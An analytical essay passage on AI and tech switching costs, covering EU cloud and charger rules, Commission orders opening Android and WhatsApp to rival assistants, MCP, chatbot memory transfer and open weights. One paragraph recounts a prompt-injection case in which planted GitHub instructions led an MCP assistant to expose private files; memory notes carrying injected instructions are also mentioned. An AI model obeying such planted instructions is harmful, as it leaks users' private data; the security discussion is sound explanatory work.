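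The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud computing customers leave on two months' notice. The supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days after that, though difficult moves may take up to seven months. Suppliers may charge only what the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting custom-built services and smaller suppliers' existing contracts from many of the switching rules, while keeping the ban on charges.

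Data transfer charges are probably a small part of the cost of switching cloud suppliers. At a typical list price of 8 cents a gigabyte, taking 100 terabytes out of a cloud service costs about $8,000. If the customer's programs depend on one supplier's database, rewriting them could occupy several engineers for months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers in early 2024, yet Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. The Data Act addresses the larger cost of rewriting programs by requiring suppliers to offer open interfaces and export data in common formats, but it is too early to know how much that helps.

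The common charger is an easier case, since the law could name the connector. In 2009 the main phone makers voluntarily agreed on micro-USB. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector. A 2022 EU directive made USB-C compulsory for phones and many other small devices from December 2024, and for laptops from April 2026. Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023. Most other phones already had it, so the law mainly changed Apple's products. The Commission expected consumers to save about €250 million a year, or roughly 55 cents per person.

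If the EU had made micro-USB compulsory in 2009, it could have delayed USB-C, which came out in 2014. The directive addresses this risk by letting the Commission replace the connector without a new law. This helps only if somebody first develops a better connector, and manufacturers have less reason to do so when they cannot sell a phone that relies on it alone. A rule that names a design creates a small lock-in of its own, which may be worth accepting for a plug that already works well. Such a rule would be much riskier for AI, where nobody knows which design will be best in five years.

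### AI assistants on Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of Android, its phone operating system, to rivals of its own assistant, Gemini. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, other assistants must be able to respond to a spoken wake word, use what is on the screen and carry out tasks inside other apps. Google must provide this free of charge by 1 August 2027, but has a year longer to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

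The decision specifies what rivals must be able to do but leaves the exact technical design to Google. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give competitors access at the same time as Gemini. The decision can therefore cover future changes in Android better than a rule that described today's software.

Security is a bigger concern here than it was for telephones, because an assistant that reads the screen and sends messages could do serious damage if someone tricked it. Google may require certification for five of the features, including control of other apps. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the other six do not need it, though they include continuous access to the microphone and camera. Users still have to consent, and Google can ask the Commission to restrict another feature if it has good reason.

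Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that certification restores discretion that the draft rules had taken from Google. Google cannot revoke an assistant's certificate, but it chooses the outside certifiers and can drop them. AT&T's protective devices are a precedent for safety checks that slow competitors down. The Commission has tried to prevent a repeat by making certification free, setting a four-week limit on each assessment and requiring Google to consult it on the terms.

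MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple decided to launch its iOS 27 phone software in the EU without its new Siri AI, because the same law would require it to open the iPhone to rival assistants. Apple says the regulators rejected every safe form of access it proposed. The Commission says Apple could not produce a solution that met European privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. Whichever account is right, iPhone users in the EU have to wait for the new Siri AI, though the delay was Apple's decision and Google has not made a similar one.

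The order's effect on investment is also in dispute. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes the draft measures as well targeted and argues that they could strengthen the incentive to innovate by letting rivals in. But Google might invest less in features it has to share immediately. Nobody can measure either effect until the features are open to rivals.

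A second decision of the same date requires Google, from January 2027, to share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says the Commission may revise the anonymisation measures after independent tests. This provision is sensible but limited, because Google cannot recall data it has already shared.

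Google appealed against both decisions in September. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* quotes Google's objection that the decisions would expose private searches and weaken Android's security. According to a November analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google has also asked for a temporary suspension, reportedly only of the data sharing. The EU's courts have so far refused to suspend any DMA requirement.

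### AI assistants in WhatsApp

Meta used to let other companies' assistants run inside WhatsApp through its interface for businesses. In October 2025 it changed the terms to ban general-purpose assistants, which left only Meta AI from January 2026. In March it let competitors back in for a fee, which the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats as equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old free terms for the rest of the investigation.

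This order rests on ordinary competition law, not the DMA. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* reports that it can last until June 2029 and requires no new technology. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, argued that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Arthur gave governments much the same advice about timing.

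Meta said it would appeal. In The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), it complains that OpenAI and other very large companies will get a product for free that European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about who bears the cost, and a regulated price could have addressed it. But Meta had offered free access before it had an assistant of its own to protect. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out.

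Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that regulators can challenge a company more easily for withdrawing access than for refusing it from the start. This protects firms that have built products on an interface. It may also discourage companies from opening new interfaces, because closing them later could be hard.

### A common way to connect tools

An AI assistant is more useful if it can search a company's files, read a calendar or run a program. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of assistant and tool. Ten assistants and 200 tools would need 2,000 connections. If they all follow one standard, each needs one adapter, for a total of 210.

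Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. The assistant's software connects to a tool, and they agree on a version of the protocol.
2. The tool sends a list of the actions it offers, with a description of each.
3. The model reads the descriptions and chooses an action.
4. The software sends the request to the tool and gives the result back to the model.

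OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, even though a competitor, Anthropic, owned it. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic can no longer change the protocol to suit itself or withdraw it, as Meta did with its interface. The largest AI companies still fund the foundation, so small users may have little say in the protocol.

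The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes a company's connections portable, so its calendar and files stay connected if it changes models. But the new model may choose a different action when given the same tool description, so the company still has to pay for testing before it switches.

Easy connections also create security problems. In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, planted instructions in a public message on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An assistant that read the message through MCP then copied information from the user's private files into public view. The protocol worked as intended, connecting the assistant to both the public message and the private files. Limiting what an assistant may do in one session reduces this risk but also makes the assistant less useful.

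### Moving a chatbot's memory

Many chatbots keep notes about their users, such as their job, their family and how they like answers written. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to copy these notes from another chatbot to Claude. The user pastes in a prepared request asking the other chatbot to write out what it has stored, then pastes the reply into Claude. Google offered a similar tool for Gemini the same month and let people upload their old conversations.

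Neither method needs the old supplier's cooperation, so both are hard to block. But the old chatbot may leave things out or invent them, so the user has to check. European data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this right as excluding what the company has inferred from that data, and some of a chatbot's most useful notes could be inferences of this kind.

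The notes can also contain private facts about other people, or a harmful instruction that the old chatbot picked up from a web page. A user can read a page of notes before moving it, but is unlikely to read three years of conversations.

The user cannot move the way the old model responded. Two models given the same notes may differ in tone, judgement and how readily they disagree. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could have taken every fact it had stored about them to another chatbot and still have missed GPT-4o.

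### Open weights and learned behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour. If the weights are open, a user can move the model to another company's computers. The table compares open weights with the other tools.

| Tool | What the user can take | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | connections to files and programs | the model's way of using them |
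| Memory transfer | facts, preferences, sometimes old conversations | the model's way of responding |
| Open weights | the model with its learned behaviour | training data and methods, and future versions |

Open weights do more to protect users from losing a model than to help them switch to another. A company that trains an open model further on its own records usually can't use the result with another model. To switch to a newer one, it has to repeat the training, so it should keep the records. Licences can also limit what people do with the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

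The objections are stronger for weights than for interfaces, since users can train away a published model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall the copies. A law forcing companies to publish weights would also let competitors sell a model without paying to train it, so companies might spend less on the next one. A narrower rule could require a company to keep a withdrawn model available for a set period, or to let an independent body hold a copy. Users would then have time to adjust, and the developer could still fix dangerous faults.

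Customers of a closed model can preserve some of its behaviour when they switch by keeping examples of good answers and a set of tests, as Bun's developers could rely on their tests when they changed its programming language. Training a new model on the old one's answers would carry over more, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Regulators who want to make switching easier could limit such terms for customers who are only replacing a service they already use, but they would have to distinguish those customers from competitors who want to copy the model.

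Even then, the new model would inherit the old one's values along with its useful habits, so this kind of portability would not help someone who wants to escape those values.
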